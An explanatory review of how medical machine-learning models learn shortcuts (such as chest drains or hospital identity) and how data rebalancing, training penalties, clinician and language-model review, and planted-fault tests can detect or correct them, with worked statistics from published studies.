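Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested whether rebalancing the training data stops a model from relying on patients' sex to detect fluid around the lungs in X-rays. They chose training images so that disease and sex went together in 95% of them, then rebalanced the data by repeating images from the other 5%, which takes about 19 copies of each. Rebalancing raised the AUC from 0.46 to 0.84 on test images where the link between disease and sex was reversed, and from 0.79 to 0.88 on the ordinary test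 images.

Even so, a simple classifier could predict a patient's sex from the numbers that the rebalanced network used to detect fluid. It was correct in 67% of cases, compared with 85% before rebalancing and 50% by chance. A network can encode a fact without using it, so this does not prove that the shortcut survived. Adding a penalty on the statistical dependence between the two kinds of information reduced the classifier's accuracy to 54% and barely changed the network's AUC.

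Rebalancing requires a record of whether each image contains the shortcut. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, point out that hospitals rarely have one. The researchers train a "teacher" network on a small, carefully selected set of images. A second network then learns from the full dataset while also matching the teacher's predictions at several layers. Someone still has to select the small set, but that is much less work than labelling every image.

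Rebalancing also needs at least a few counterexamples. If every patient with a collapsed lung has a drain and nobody else does, the dataset contains no counterexamples to repeat.

### Penalising reliance during training

A penalty leaves the disputed feature in the data but makes it costly to use. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced the form that later work builds on. For a model with two possible outcomes, training minimises

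prediction error + λ × Σ [ Aₙⱼ × ∂(log p₀ + log p₁) / ∂xₙⱼ ]²

together with the usual penalty on large weights. Here xₙⱼ is the value of feature j for patient n, and p₁ and p₀ are the predicted probabilities that this patient does and does not have the outcome. An expert sets Aₙⱼ to 1 where the feature should not matter and to 0 elsewhere. The derivative measures how much the output changes when the feature's value changes slightly.

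With two outcomes, the derivative equals (1 − 2p₁) times the slope of the log-odds. For a patient with a predicted risk of 20%, a slope of 0.5 adds a penalty of (0.6 × 0.5)² = 0.09 times λ, while a slope of 0.1 adds only 0.0036 times λ. If two models predict equally well, the one that hardly responds to the disputed feature therefore has the lower training loss. A weakness of this version is that the penalty is zero at a predicted risk of 50%, however steep the slope is.

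Ross and colleagues chose a penalty over deletion because experts' annotations may be imprecise and a feature can be irrelevant for some patients but useful for others. The Boston study's penalty on disputed rules uses the same idea but applies to the weights of readable rules.

As in the Boston study, testing on held-back patients from the same source is a poor way to choose λ. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty is about as large as the prediction error. If the penalty is much larger, the model does no better than guessing.

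They tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. The shade of the patch indicated the digit during training but was random in the test. Without the penalty, the network was 99.6% accurate in training and 55% accurate in the test. The penalty raised test accuracy to about 96%, the level for ordinary digits. When nobody knows which feature to penalise, they suggest that developers train a model, penalise whatever it relied on most, train another, and repeat. An expert can then choose among several models that are similarly accurate for different reasons.

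Correcting the model was harder with X-rays. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) built two tasks. In the training data, 90% of the sick patients came from one hospital in one task, and had X-rays taken from one direction in the other. The researchers reversed these patterns in the test images. For each task, they marked the region where the disease should be visible and discouraged the network from using anything outside it.

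| Method | AUC, enlarged heart (two hospitals) | AUC, pneumonia (two X-ray directions) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Penalty from Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| GradMask, a similar penalty | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| No correction, data without the shortcut | 0.93 | 0.76 |

ActDiff scrambles everything outside the marked region and penalises any resulting change in the network's activations. It helped most with pneumonia, although its heat maps matched the radiologists' boxes less well than the uncorrected network's did. GradMask produced the best-matching maps for pneumonia, but its AUC was no better than chance. Developers should therefore judge a correction by how well the network performs on images where the shortcut no longer works, not by whether the heat maps look better.

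One likely reason for the poor results is that a hospital's equipment affects the whole image, including the marked region, where these penalties don't apply. Correcting for a shortcut that isn't there can also make a model perform worse. When Viviano and colleagues used ActDiff on data without the misleading pattern, the AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.63 for enlarged hearts and from 0.76 to 0.60 for pneumonia. Their datasets were small and the reversals extreme, so the effects may be milder in practice.

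### Two corrections of the chest-drain shortcut

Two studies from 2026 tested ways to stop a network from detecting the chest drain instead of the collapsed lung. A clinician identified this shortcut in one study, and a language model identified it in the other.

In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026), clinicians directed a coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, in ordinary language. A clinician who knew that doctors insert drains after the diagnosis asked for a model that did not depend on them. The training images had no drain labels, so the agent proposed building a drain detector from a small public dataset, and the clinician agreed. The detector found every drain in its own test set and was 97.1% accurate overall.

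The agent used the detector's labels to balance the training images. It also added an adversary, a second network trained to recognise drains from the first network's internal numbers, while the first was trained to prevent this. The model's dependence on drains, measured by partial correlation, fell from 0.53 to 0.07. The share of false positives that were on images with a drain fell from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% expected if drains played no role. On images without a drain, the AUC rose in every patient group tested, with the largest increase in Nagoya, from 0.701 to 0.898.

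These are large gains on the patients who matter most, but the agent changed several things at once, so nobody can tell which change helped. In the test by Müller and Berens, adding an adversary to rebalancing lowered the AUC on the reversed X-rays from 0.84 to 0.72. The same detector also labeled the drains for both training and testing, so any kind of drain it misses could have gone unlabeled in both.

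The agent also wrote a user guide that restricts the model's use, stating that the model is not validated for patients who already have a drain. The model finds only 55% of collapsed lungs in these patients, compared with 68% at the default cut-off in patients without a drain.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, made the problem as hard as possible in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. Half of their 1,152 training X-rays showed both a collapsed lung and a drain, and the other half showed neither, so the training set had no counterexamples to repeat.

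The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the image network's internal numbers into 12,288 features and kept the 120 that best separated the two groups. They showed Claude Opus 5.5 the five X-rays on which each feature was strongest, with the active area highlighted, and had it score the feature from 0 to 10. In one prompt, they explained the drain problem and asked how specifically the feature marked a tube or line. In the other, they did not mention drains and asked only whether the feature marked something other than evidence of a collapsed lung. They kept 24 features from the first prompt and 38 from the second, with 18 in common. The second list also included heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders.

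The team then used the selected features to sort 600 other X-rays into those that showed the suspicious patterns strongly and those that barely showed them. The average difference between the two sets gave a direction in the network's internal numbers. During training, the team penalised the classifier for responding to that direction and, in some versions, to several related ones.

Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of drain and disease. It was 33.3% without correction and 56.0% for a model trained on balanced data. With the language model's features, several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded 56.0%.

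That result is imprecise because the test set had only 100 patients, 25 in each group. One patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points, and an accuracy of 56% among 25 patients has a 95% interval of roughly 37% to 73%. A model that is right about half the time in its worst group is also not ready for a hospital. The correction also used drain labels. The language model was not given them, but the researchers used them to balance the 600 X-rays and to choose the settings that worked best on validation patients.

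| | Zhao and colleagues | Fel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who identified the shortcut | A clinician | A language model, among 120 features |
| Correction | Balanced training and an adversary | Penalty on directions inside the network |
| Use of drain labels | Training and testing | Balancing 600 images, choosing settings, testing |
| Main result | AUC without a drain up from 0.701 to 0.898 in Nagoya | Worst-group accuracy up from 33.3% to 56.0% or more in several versions |

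The table shows that the clinician and the language model contributed different things. The clinician supplied one fact about the order of events in treatment, which the coding agent could turn into a correction without further medical help. The language model looked through 120 unlabelled patterns, which few radiologists would have time to do, and flagged several that nobody had asked about. Because the studies used different measures and data, the table cannot show which was the better reviewer.

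Neither study shows that its reviewer could find an unknown shortcut. Researchers have written about chest drains in these datasets since 2019, so the clinician and the language model may both have known what to expect. Zhao and colleagues did not report asking the agent to look for shortcuts before the clinician mentioned drains.

### Language models as reviewers

Planted faults show more clearly how reliable such a reviewer is. Liu and Yang made 24 altered copies of their stroke models. Some copies predicted too low a risk for one group of patients, some reversed the effect of an established risk factor, and some made the predicted risk jump at an arbitrary value. GPT-6 Astra examined each copy three times and could only enter invented patients and read the predictions. It found the fault in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68 of those. All three misses were on the same copy, where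 the reversed risk factor had a smaller effect than any other reversed factor, so repeating the review did little to protect against missing a fault.

It also raised many false or trivial alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed a check the researchers had set in advance. Most of those failures described something real but very small in the model, such as a slight step in a curve. The researchers could find no basis for about 15% of the checkable reports. Models without a planted fault drew more reports than models with one, an average of 17 per run compared with 10.

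A purpose-written script found all 24 faults without a language model, but the people who wrote it knew which three kinds to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors. The language model's instructions also described the three kinds of fault, but it had no list of risk factors. The instructions in the chest X-ray study likewise mentioned medical devices, text and image borders. Neither study tested how well a language model finds a kind of fault that nobody has described to it.

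A hospital could use a language model to suggest possible problems, have a program test the clinical model for each one, and give the panel only those that are confirmed and large enough to matter. The panel would still have to decide what a confirmed problem means. For example, a program can establish that the clinical model lowers the predicted risk for people with asthma. A language model may well be able to give the usual explanation by now, but it has no information about how quickly this hospital treats such patients unless someone provides it.

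## Testing whether expert review improved the model

After the developers correct a model, the hospital needs to know whether the panel's work improved it. A good AUC for the corrected model isn't enough to show this, because the uncorrected model might have done just as well.

### Comparing two versions of the same model

A fair test compares the model with the panel's changes to the model without them. The developers train both versions on the same patients with the same algorithm and tune them with equal effort, so that they differ only in the panel's changes. They fix both versions before anyone looks at the test patients' data. These patients should come from a later period or, better, from other hospitals. The developers then report the difference in performance with a 95% interval.

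Both versions make predictions for the same people, so the developers can compare them patient by patient. Suppose they try an invented sepsis model on 400 later patients:

| | Unreviewed version right | Unreviewed version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed version right | 300 | 34 |
| Reviewed version wrong | 22 | 44 |

The reviewed version is right for 334 patients (83.5%) and the unreviewed one for 322 (80.5%), a gain of three percentage points. The whole gain comes from the 56 patients for whom only one version is right. Its standard error is

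√(34 + 22 − (34 − 22)² / 400) / 400 = 1.9 percentage points

so the 95% interval runs from −0.7 to 6.7. The review may well have helped, but this test cannot rule out that it made no difference. For the AUC, developers can draw bootstrap samples of the test patients, calculate both AUCs in each sample and see how much the difference varies.

Researchers should sample whole patients, not single scores or hospital stays, because data from the same patient tend to be alike. In experiments on surgical videos, Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025) found that ignoring how data are grouped can understate uncertainty and even change which algorithm ranks first (*Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*).

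A model's performance also varies by chance with the choice of training patients. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, reported a COVID-19 X-ray model with an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution. The second set overlapped with the first in time but continued for almost a year longer. To investigate the gap, they redrew the training set 200 times. Developers who train each version of a model only once cannot tell whether a difference in performance comes from the expert review or from the choice of training patients.

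A panel usually removes features, and this may make the model better or worse no matter who chose them. If the panel removes 18 features, the developers can therefore build a third version that leaves out 18 features chosen by a statistical rule. If both smaller versions perform better than the full model by the same amount, the clinicians' judgement was not the reason.

Some studies that credit an "expert in the loop" do not test expert review of features. Samaras, Moustakidis and colleagues (2023), in *Classification models for assessing coronary artery disease instances*, gave their models the doctor's diagnosis as a feature. The best accuracy was 83.0% with it and 78.3% without it, while the doctor alone was right in 78.8% of cases. The doctor had seen heart scans that were not among the other features, so the diagnosis added new information about each patient. A feature review adds no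 such information, so any benefit has to come from better use of the existing records.

### Why a random split can make a good correction look harmful

Developers often test a model on a random part of their original data because they already have it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, show that this can be badly misleading. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) near Washington and a network in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

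With rates that far apart, a network can do well by recognising the hospital. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network that the team trained to recognise the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from those two hospitals. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but most other parts of the image also revealed the hospital.

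The team then built sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two hospitals. In each set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and the team varied only how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate in the training data | AUC, new patients from the same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |

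Suppose a panel had spotted the problem and asked the developers to balance the two hospitals. The correction would appear to lower AUC by 0.16 on a random split, but it would raise AUC by 0.09 in Indiana. The lost 0.16 had come from recognising the hospital, which does not help with patients in Indiana. The Boston intensive care model followed the same pattern when the team removed disputed rules.

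The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there had the pneumonia label. The 95% intervals are 0.552 to 0.730 for the unbalanced network and 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced one, and Zech and colleagues do not give an interval for the difference between the two. Networks that the team trained at Mount Sinai or the NIH alone did not do significantly worse in Indiana than where they were trained. Patients and labels differ between hospitals in many ways that can raise or lower an AUC, so a drop from one hospital to the next is weak evidence about a review's effect. It is more useful to compare the two versions in the same new hospital.

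Testing on later patients from the original hospital is weaker. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether every portable X-ray came from a ward or the emergency department. The wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Next year's patients would probably go through the same scanners, so a model could still use this shortcut. Even testing at a distant hospital won't reveal a shortcut that exists everywhere, such as the chest drain.

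### ADHD and the limbic system

Itani, Rossignol and colleagues (2019), in *Towards interpretable machine learning models for diagnosis aid*, let an expert redirect a model that used brain scans to recognise attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in children. Each child was described by 120 features: age, sex, IQ, handedness and how much the scanner signal varied in each of 116 brain regions while the child was at rest. An automatic filter kept sex and seven of the regions, and an algorithm built a decision tree from these features using data from 210 children.

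The expert then read the tree. All but one of its regions belonged to a circuit in the limbic system, a group of brain structures involved in emotion and memory. The exception was part of the right temporal lobe, and its role in the tree was hard to interpret. The team suspected that this region was a proxy for a limbic one, so they built a second tree from only sex and 26 limbic regions. The second tree was shorter and used one region for girls, the left amygdala, and two for boys.

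The second tree was right for 30 of 41 test children, or 73.2%, with a 95% interval of about 58% to 84%. But 29 of the 41 had ADHD, so diagnosing every child with ADHD would have been right for 70.7%. That rule would be useless in a clinic because it would misdiagnose all 12 healthy children. The tree correctly identified seven of them, and its balanced accuracy was 69%, compared with 50% for the rule, so it had probably learned something.

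Itani and colleagues report no test accuracy for the first tree, so we cannot tell whether the expert's change helped. They compare the second tree with four earlier studies, which scored between 37.0% and 63.8% on the same test sample, but those studies used other methods, so the difference in accuracy does not measure the expert's contribution. The test sample of 41 children would also have been too small to compare the two trees. Even if it made no new mistakes, the second tree would have had to correct at least six of the first tree's mistakes to reach the usual level of statistical significance.

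The medical argument for the limbic system is also weaker than it looks. The team found published support for the regions in the first tree, including the temporal region they later excluded. Research has linked ADHD to so many brain regions that an expert could probably defend most lists of them. A better check would be to build several hundred trees, each from sex and 26 randomly chosen regions, and count how many do as well as the limbic tree.

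### Laboratory tests in severe asthma

In *Feature engineering with clinical expert knowledge*, Roe, Jawa and colleagues (2020) compared features chosen by clinicians with features chosen statistically. They predicted death in hospital for 7,777 intensive care admissions of patients with an asthma diagnosis or asthma medication, using MIMIC-III, the later release of the Boston records.

They looked for what they call triplets: a laboratory result, then a prescription or procedure, then the next result of the same test. For each triplet they calculated the mutual information between the change in the result (up, down or none) and death:

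Σ P(x, y) × log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

Here x is the kind of change, y is whether the patient died, and the sum covers all six combinations. The score is zero if the change is unrelated to death. In an invented example from the paper, a laboratory value stays the same after a drug in 25 of 38 survivors but in 12 of 62 patients who died, which gives a score of 0.115. For another drug, the changes are nearly the same in both groups, which gives a score of 0.0003.

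Three members of the team then reviewed 753 triplets and kept the 82 that made clinical sense for asthma. The score was poor at finding these. The clinicians kept four of the 20 highest-scoring prescription triplets and four of the 20 highest-scoring procedure triplets, with none of the procedures in the top ten. Drawing 20 of each type at random would have found two or three of the prescription triplets they kept and about two of the procedure triplets.

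Roe and colleagues conclude that the score cannot replace clinical input. That is true if the aim is to find patterns relevant to asthma. But the score measures a link with death, and intensive care patients with asthma die of many other causes. The mismatch between the score and clinical judgment therefore does not show that the high-scoring triplets were bad predictors.

The clinicians' 82 triplets involved 11 laboratory tests. The team trained models on those 11 and on the tests that ranked highest statistically:

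| Laboratory tests in the model | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, gradient boosting | AUC, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 top-ranked | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 16 top-ranked | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| 11 from the clinicians | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 42 top-ranked | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.63 |

This is the right kind of comparison, and it slightly favours the clinicians. Their 11 tests did about as well as all 42 and a little better than the 16 with the best statistics. But the paper gives no confidence intervals. With 1,555 test patients, each AUC is uncertain by about 0.03 either way, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The test patients also came from the same hospital as the training patients.

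The team measured complexity by counting the nonzero weights. In logistic regression, the count fell from 1,058 with 42 tests to 614 with the clinicians' 11. That is still too many for anyone to read, since each test enters the model as 240 numbers (five summary figures for each of 48 hours). The shorter list is still useful to a panel, which can discuss 11 tests in an afternoon.

Adding age group, sex and ethnicity also simplified the model. With all 42 tests kept, this reduced the count to 619 and raised the AUC from 0.64 to 0.73. Applying the clinicians' filter as well reduced the count further, to 448, with an AUC of 0.72.

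The paper reports that 49% of the patients died, which casts doubt on all of these results. In the earlier release of the same hospital's records, the death rate was only 28% even among patients in a deep coma without a breathing tube. The death label may be wrong or the sample may be unusual, and either problem would matter more than the choice of laboratory tests.

### Toronto's delirium model

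Delirium, a sudden confusion during an illness, is common in older hospital patients, and staff often miss it. In *Can Physician Expertise Improve Machine Learning Identification of Delirium?*, Qin, Ye and colleagues (2026) built models from 3,862 admissions to six Toronto hospitals, about a quarter of them with delirium. For one version, the lasso made a first selection of features, then physicians reviewed these and kept the ones that made clinical sense. Another version used fully automatic selection.

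The team trained both versions on admissions from April 2010 to September 2014 and tested them on those from the next six months. With gradient boosting, the physician-guided version had an F1 score of 0.719 and the automated one 0.652. The published percentages imply that the physician-guided version caught 97 of 133 cases with 40 false alarms, while the automated version caught 87 with 47 false alarms.

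The paper gives inconsistent numbers for this apparently clear gain on later patients. It lists 104 admissions in this test set, but its percentages imply 133 cases of delirium. A test set of 509 would fit, and 509 is also the number left when the 3,353 admissions reportedly used for training are subtracted from the total of 3,862. Another table gives an F1 score of 0.646 for what it describes as the same period.

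The paper doesn't report an interval for the difference either. If the test set had 509 admissions, the physicians' version was right for 17 more of them. By the method in the sepsis example, this difference would be statistically significant only if the two versions differed in correctness on fewer than about 75 admissions. The paper doesn't report that number.

Qin and colleagues also divided the five years into ten periods and tested both versions on each period after training on the other nine. The automated version had a higher average F1 score (0.749 against 0.701) but varied far more, with a standard deviation of 0.136 compared with 0.024. The physicians' version scored between 0.646 and 0.719, so the headline comparison used the period in which that version did best.

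With only ten periods and so much variation, the automated version's average is uncertain by about 0.1 either way, so the data cannot show which version was better overall. A hospital might still prefer the steadier one, since a model that works well one year and badly the next is hard to rely on. The paper's statement that the physicians' version had the better F1 score in every period contradicts the averages. Most of these tests also used later patients to predict earlier ones, which no hospital can do.

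It is also unclear how much of the physicians' selection the model used. According to the paper, the physicians left 324 features, compared with 301 in the automated version, but recursive feature elimination then cut the inputs to 20.

### Leakage that looks medically sensible

One of the strongest features in the physicians' version was F05, the diagnosis code for delirium. Others were the number of orders for antipsychotics, which doctors give to agitated patients, and where the patient went after discharge. The physicians' list of important factors also included length of stay and death.

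Most of these features describe things that happen after delirium begins, although any doctor would agree that they are relevant to it. Patients with delirium stay in hospital longer, die more often and are more likely to leave for a nursing home. The code means that someone has already diagnosed delirium. The feature with the largest weight was a probability of delirium that software had calculated from the text of CT and MRI reports. Such reports often begin with the reason for the scan, so the text may simply contain the word "confused".

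Qin and colleagues reply that the tool is better understood as helping to detect delirium in routine hospital data than as a pure early warning. They add that the diagnosis codes are independent of the label, which came from a separate review of patients' charts.

The reply is reasonable for one use, counting past cases of delirium. A hospital doing this can use everything in the finished record, including the discharge destination, and it needs such a tool because staff often fail to code the condition. A fair comparison would then include a very simple rule, such as counting every patient who has the delirium code or an antipsychotic order. The paper does not report how much the model adds to such a rule.

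The reply does not address the paper's other aims. A model that needs the discharge destination cannot help a doctor on the ward, yet Qin and colleagues stress that up to 40% of delirium cases are preventable, and one requirement they agreed with the physicians was to model its onset from data recorded beforehand.

A test on later patients would not expose this fault, because their finished records contain the same codes. The team tested the physicians' version on 358 admissions from 2018 to 2020 and found an AUC of 0.900, without an automated version for comparison. To test the model as an early warning, developers would have to rebuild each record as it stood at a fixed time, such as 24 hours after admission, leave out patients who already had delirium, and run both versions on the remaining records. The physicians' advantage might be larger in that test, or it might disappear or reverse.

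### When the label is wrong

Even in a perfect comparison, both versions of the model are scored against the same label. If that label is wrong, the version with the higher score may just be better at predicting the wrong thing.

A 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues drew wide attention to the algorithm that used the cost of care as a measure of illness. Health systems used this commercial product to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill White patients, and the algorithm gave them lower scores.

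Like a feature review, an accuracy test would have missed this fault. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the algorithm predicted cost equally well for Black and White patients. According to *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, correcting the bias would have raised the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. These figures come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out, so the effect may differ elsewhere.

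With a label like this, a change that raises the AUC can make the model worse for patients. For example, the number of past specialist visits may improve predictions of cost partly because it reflects who can get an appointment. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same case to study how the choice of risk factors affects which patients a programme selects.

The features sometimes point to a problem with the label. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model whose significant predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. These have little to do with strokes but are common in people who see doctors often. A panel that noticed them could ask whether the label records who had a stroke or who had one diagnosed. The cost algorithm's features may not have contained such a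 clue, so the checklist includes a direct question about whether the predicted outcome is a fair stand-in for patients' health or needs. Developers can also test both versions against a second outcome closer to need, such as the number of active chronic illnesses.

### The Epic sepsis model outside its first hospitals

A feature list also cannot show how a model will perform in another hospital. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Epic trains its models on data from a few hospitals and offers them to customers as they are or after local adjustment.

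Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. The company's fact sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Researchers in Michigan tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63, as reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. Part of the dispute was about how to define sepsis. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which is not the definition that matters to a hospital or its patients.

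Tuttle and colleagues note that outside studies of this version have found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Some of that range comes from differences between hospitals as well as differences in method, such as whether researchers counted scores from after treatment had begun. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. These hospitals were all running the same model, so a panel reading its features could not have predicted at which hospitals it would fail.

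A panel could have caught the first version's use of antibiotics as predictors. This fault is a form of leakage, and Wong and colleagues suggest that it contributed to the model's poor results.

The 2026 meta-analysis combined 22 outside studies of Epic's tools and found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Epic replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of those studies had tested its first-generation models, and it pointed to Wong and colleagues' evaluation of the second sepsis model.

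That evaluation supports the reply. On the same patients at four health systems, the first version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and the second had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. With cut-offs that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by the first version had sepsis, compared with 13% to 26% for the second, so most alerts were still false.

Wong and colleagues' comparison is a good example of how to test a feature review. After each health system switched to the second version, the first kept running in the background, so both scored the same patients in real time. One weakness is that only the second version's alerts reached the staff. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Because these are part of the definition of sepsis, the second version could look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the switch, which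 makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

The comparison cannot show which change made the second version better. Epic had replaced logistic regression with decision trees and addressed earlier criticisms of the model's design, and each health system had tuned the new model on its own past patients. Any of these changes could account for the gain, so the comparison is not evidence that dealing with a faulty feature was enough.

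The second version also depends on how quickly a hospital gets blood counts. Its scores are unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no count yet. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at one health system and 30% at another. A blood count is a sensible feature for a sepsis model, but a panel would have to know how fast the local laboratory is to see the problem.

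In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

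## Testing whether clinicians notice a faulty model

When a panel approves every feature, the model may be sound or the panel may have missed its faults. The Toronto physicians kept the diagnosis code for delirium in a model of delirium, and nothing in their review indicated the problem. To measure how often reviewers miss faults, a hospital has to include known faults in what they review.

### Planting faults

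Airports test baggage screeners by using software to add pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags. A hospital can test the reviewers of a model in a similar way. A developer who is not on the review panel damages a copy of the model, for example by turning a curve upside down or adding a result that staff learn only after the diagnosis. The reviewers agree to the testing in advance but do not know where the faults are, and the hospital never uses the damaged copy on a ward. To test doctors at the bedside, the developer instead plants wrong scores among practice cases.

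*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test of this kind with ten cases. The researchers shuffled the explanations, giving each feature another feature's contribution. Experts then checked that no shuffled explanation fit a rare but real kind of patient. Doctors chose an insulin dose on their own, then with the model's dose, then with the false explanation as well. The researchers measured how the doctors' accuracy and confidence changed. A hospital running such a test should also ask the doctors whether anything looked wrong, because a doctor can choose a good dose without reading the explanation.

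The hospital needs to count the sound features that reviewers reject as well as the faults they catch, since a panel that rejects everything catches every fault. Suppose a panel reviews 50 features, ten of them faulty, and catches eight of the faults but rejects 12 of the 40 sound features, or 30%. If a real model has two faults among 40 features, the same panel would on average catch 1.6 faults and reject 11.4 sound features, so only about one in eight of its rejections would be justified.

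A perfect score on a short test proves less than it seems to. If a panel misses a share m of all faults, its chance of catching ten out of ten is (1 − m)¹⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26

so a panel that catches all ten may still miss up to 26% of such faults (the 95% upper bound). To bring the bound below 10%, it would have to catch 29 out of 29, and to bring it below 5%, 59 out of 59. The bound also covers only faults like the planted ones. A panel that spots ten upside-down curves may still miss leakage.

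Adding reviewers helps less when they have similar training, because they tend to miss the same faults. If three reviewers each catch half the faults and their errors are independent, all three miss a fault with probability 0.5³, so together they catch 87.5%. Suppose instead that half the faults are easy, so that each reviewer catches 90% of them, and half are hard, so that each catches 10%. Each reviewer still catches half of all faults, but together the three catch 99.9% of the easy ones and 27.1% of the hard ones, or 63.5% overall. A laboratory technician who knows different things would add more than a fourth doctor from the same department.

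Even a long test probably overestimates how well reviewers notice faults, because it contains more faults than a real model. Someone who has just found three is likely to keep looking.

### Shortcuts that nobody had mentioned

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted shortcuts in image models to test whether explanations would expose them. They used X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs. In one of the hand datasets, they put a hospital's tag on every image of a child before puberty, so that a network could learn to recognise the tag instead of the bones. In other datasets, the shortcut was a striped pattern or a blurred background.

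The researchers first checked that the network had learned to rely on the tag. They added the tag to images that the network had placed in other age groups, and counted how many it then moved to the pre-puberty group. They called a network faulty if more than 85% of the images moved and sound if fewer than 10% did. Any study that plants a fault should include a check like this, because reviewers can't be blamed for missing something the model does not use.

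When the tag was in the picture, heat maps of the faulty network highlighted it. But heat maps of sound networks often highlighted it too, which would lead a reviewer to reject a good model. None of the heat-map methods reliably revealed the blur. A reviewer who did not know about the tag and looked only at images without one would see no sign of the fault in the maps.

The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers.

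| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning or an explanation, people recommended the faulty model as readily as the sound one. Heat maps made them more doubtful, but their rating of 3 did not amount to a rejection. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. Concept scores measure how strongly a model responds to a pattern that the user has defined with examples, so the method can test for the tag only if someone has already thought of it.

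The participants were judging dogs, and a radiologist might notice an odd tag sooner. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a computed measure to argue that some explanations do contain information about unknown shortcuts. If so, software could help search for shortcuts, but the measure does not show that a person would notice them.

### Clinicians with a deliberately biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known test with clinicians in *JAMA* in 2023. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of sudden respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. After two cases without AI, they saw three with predictions from a normal model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one, which,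 for example, treated old age as a sign of pneumonia. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps meant to explain the predictions.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the predictions added or took away.

| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

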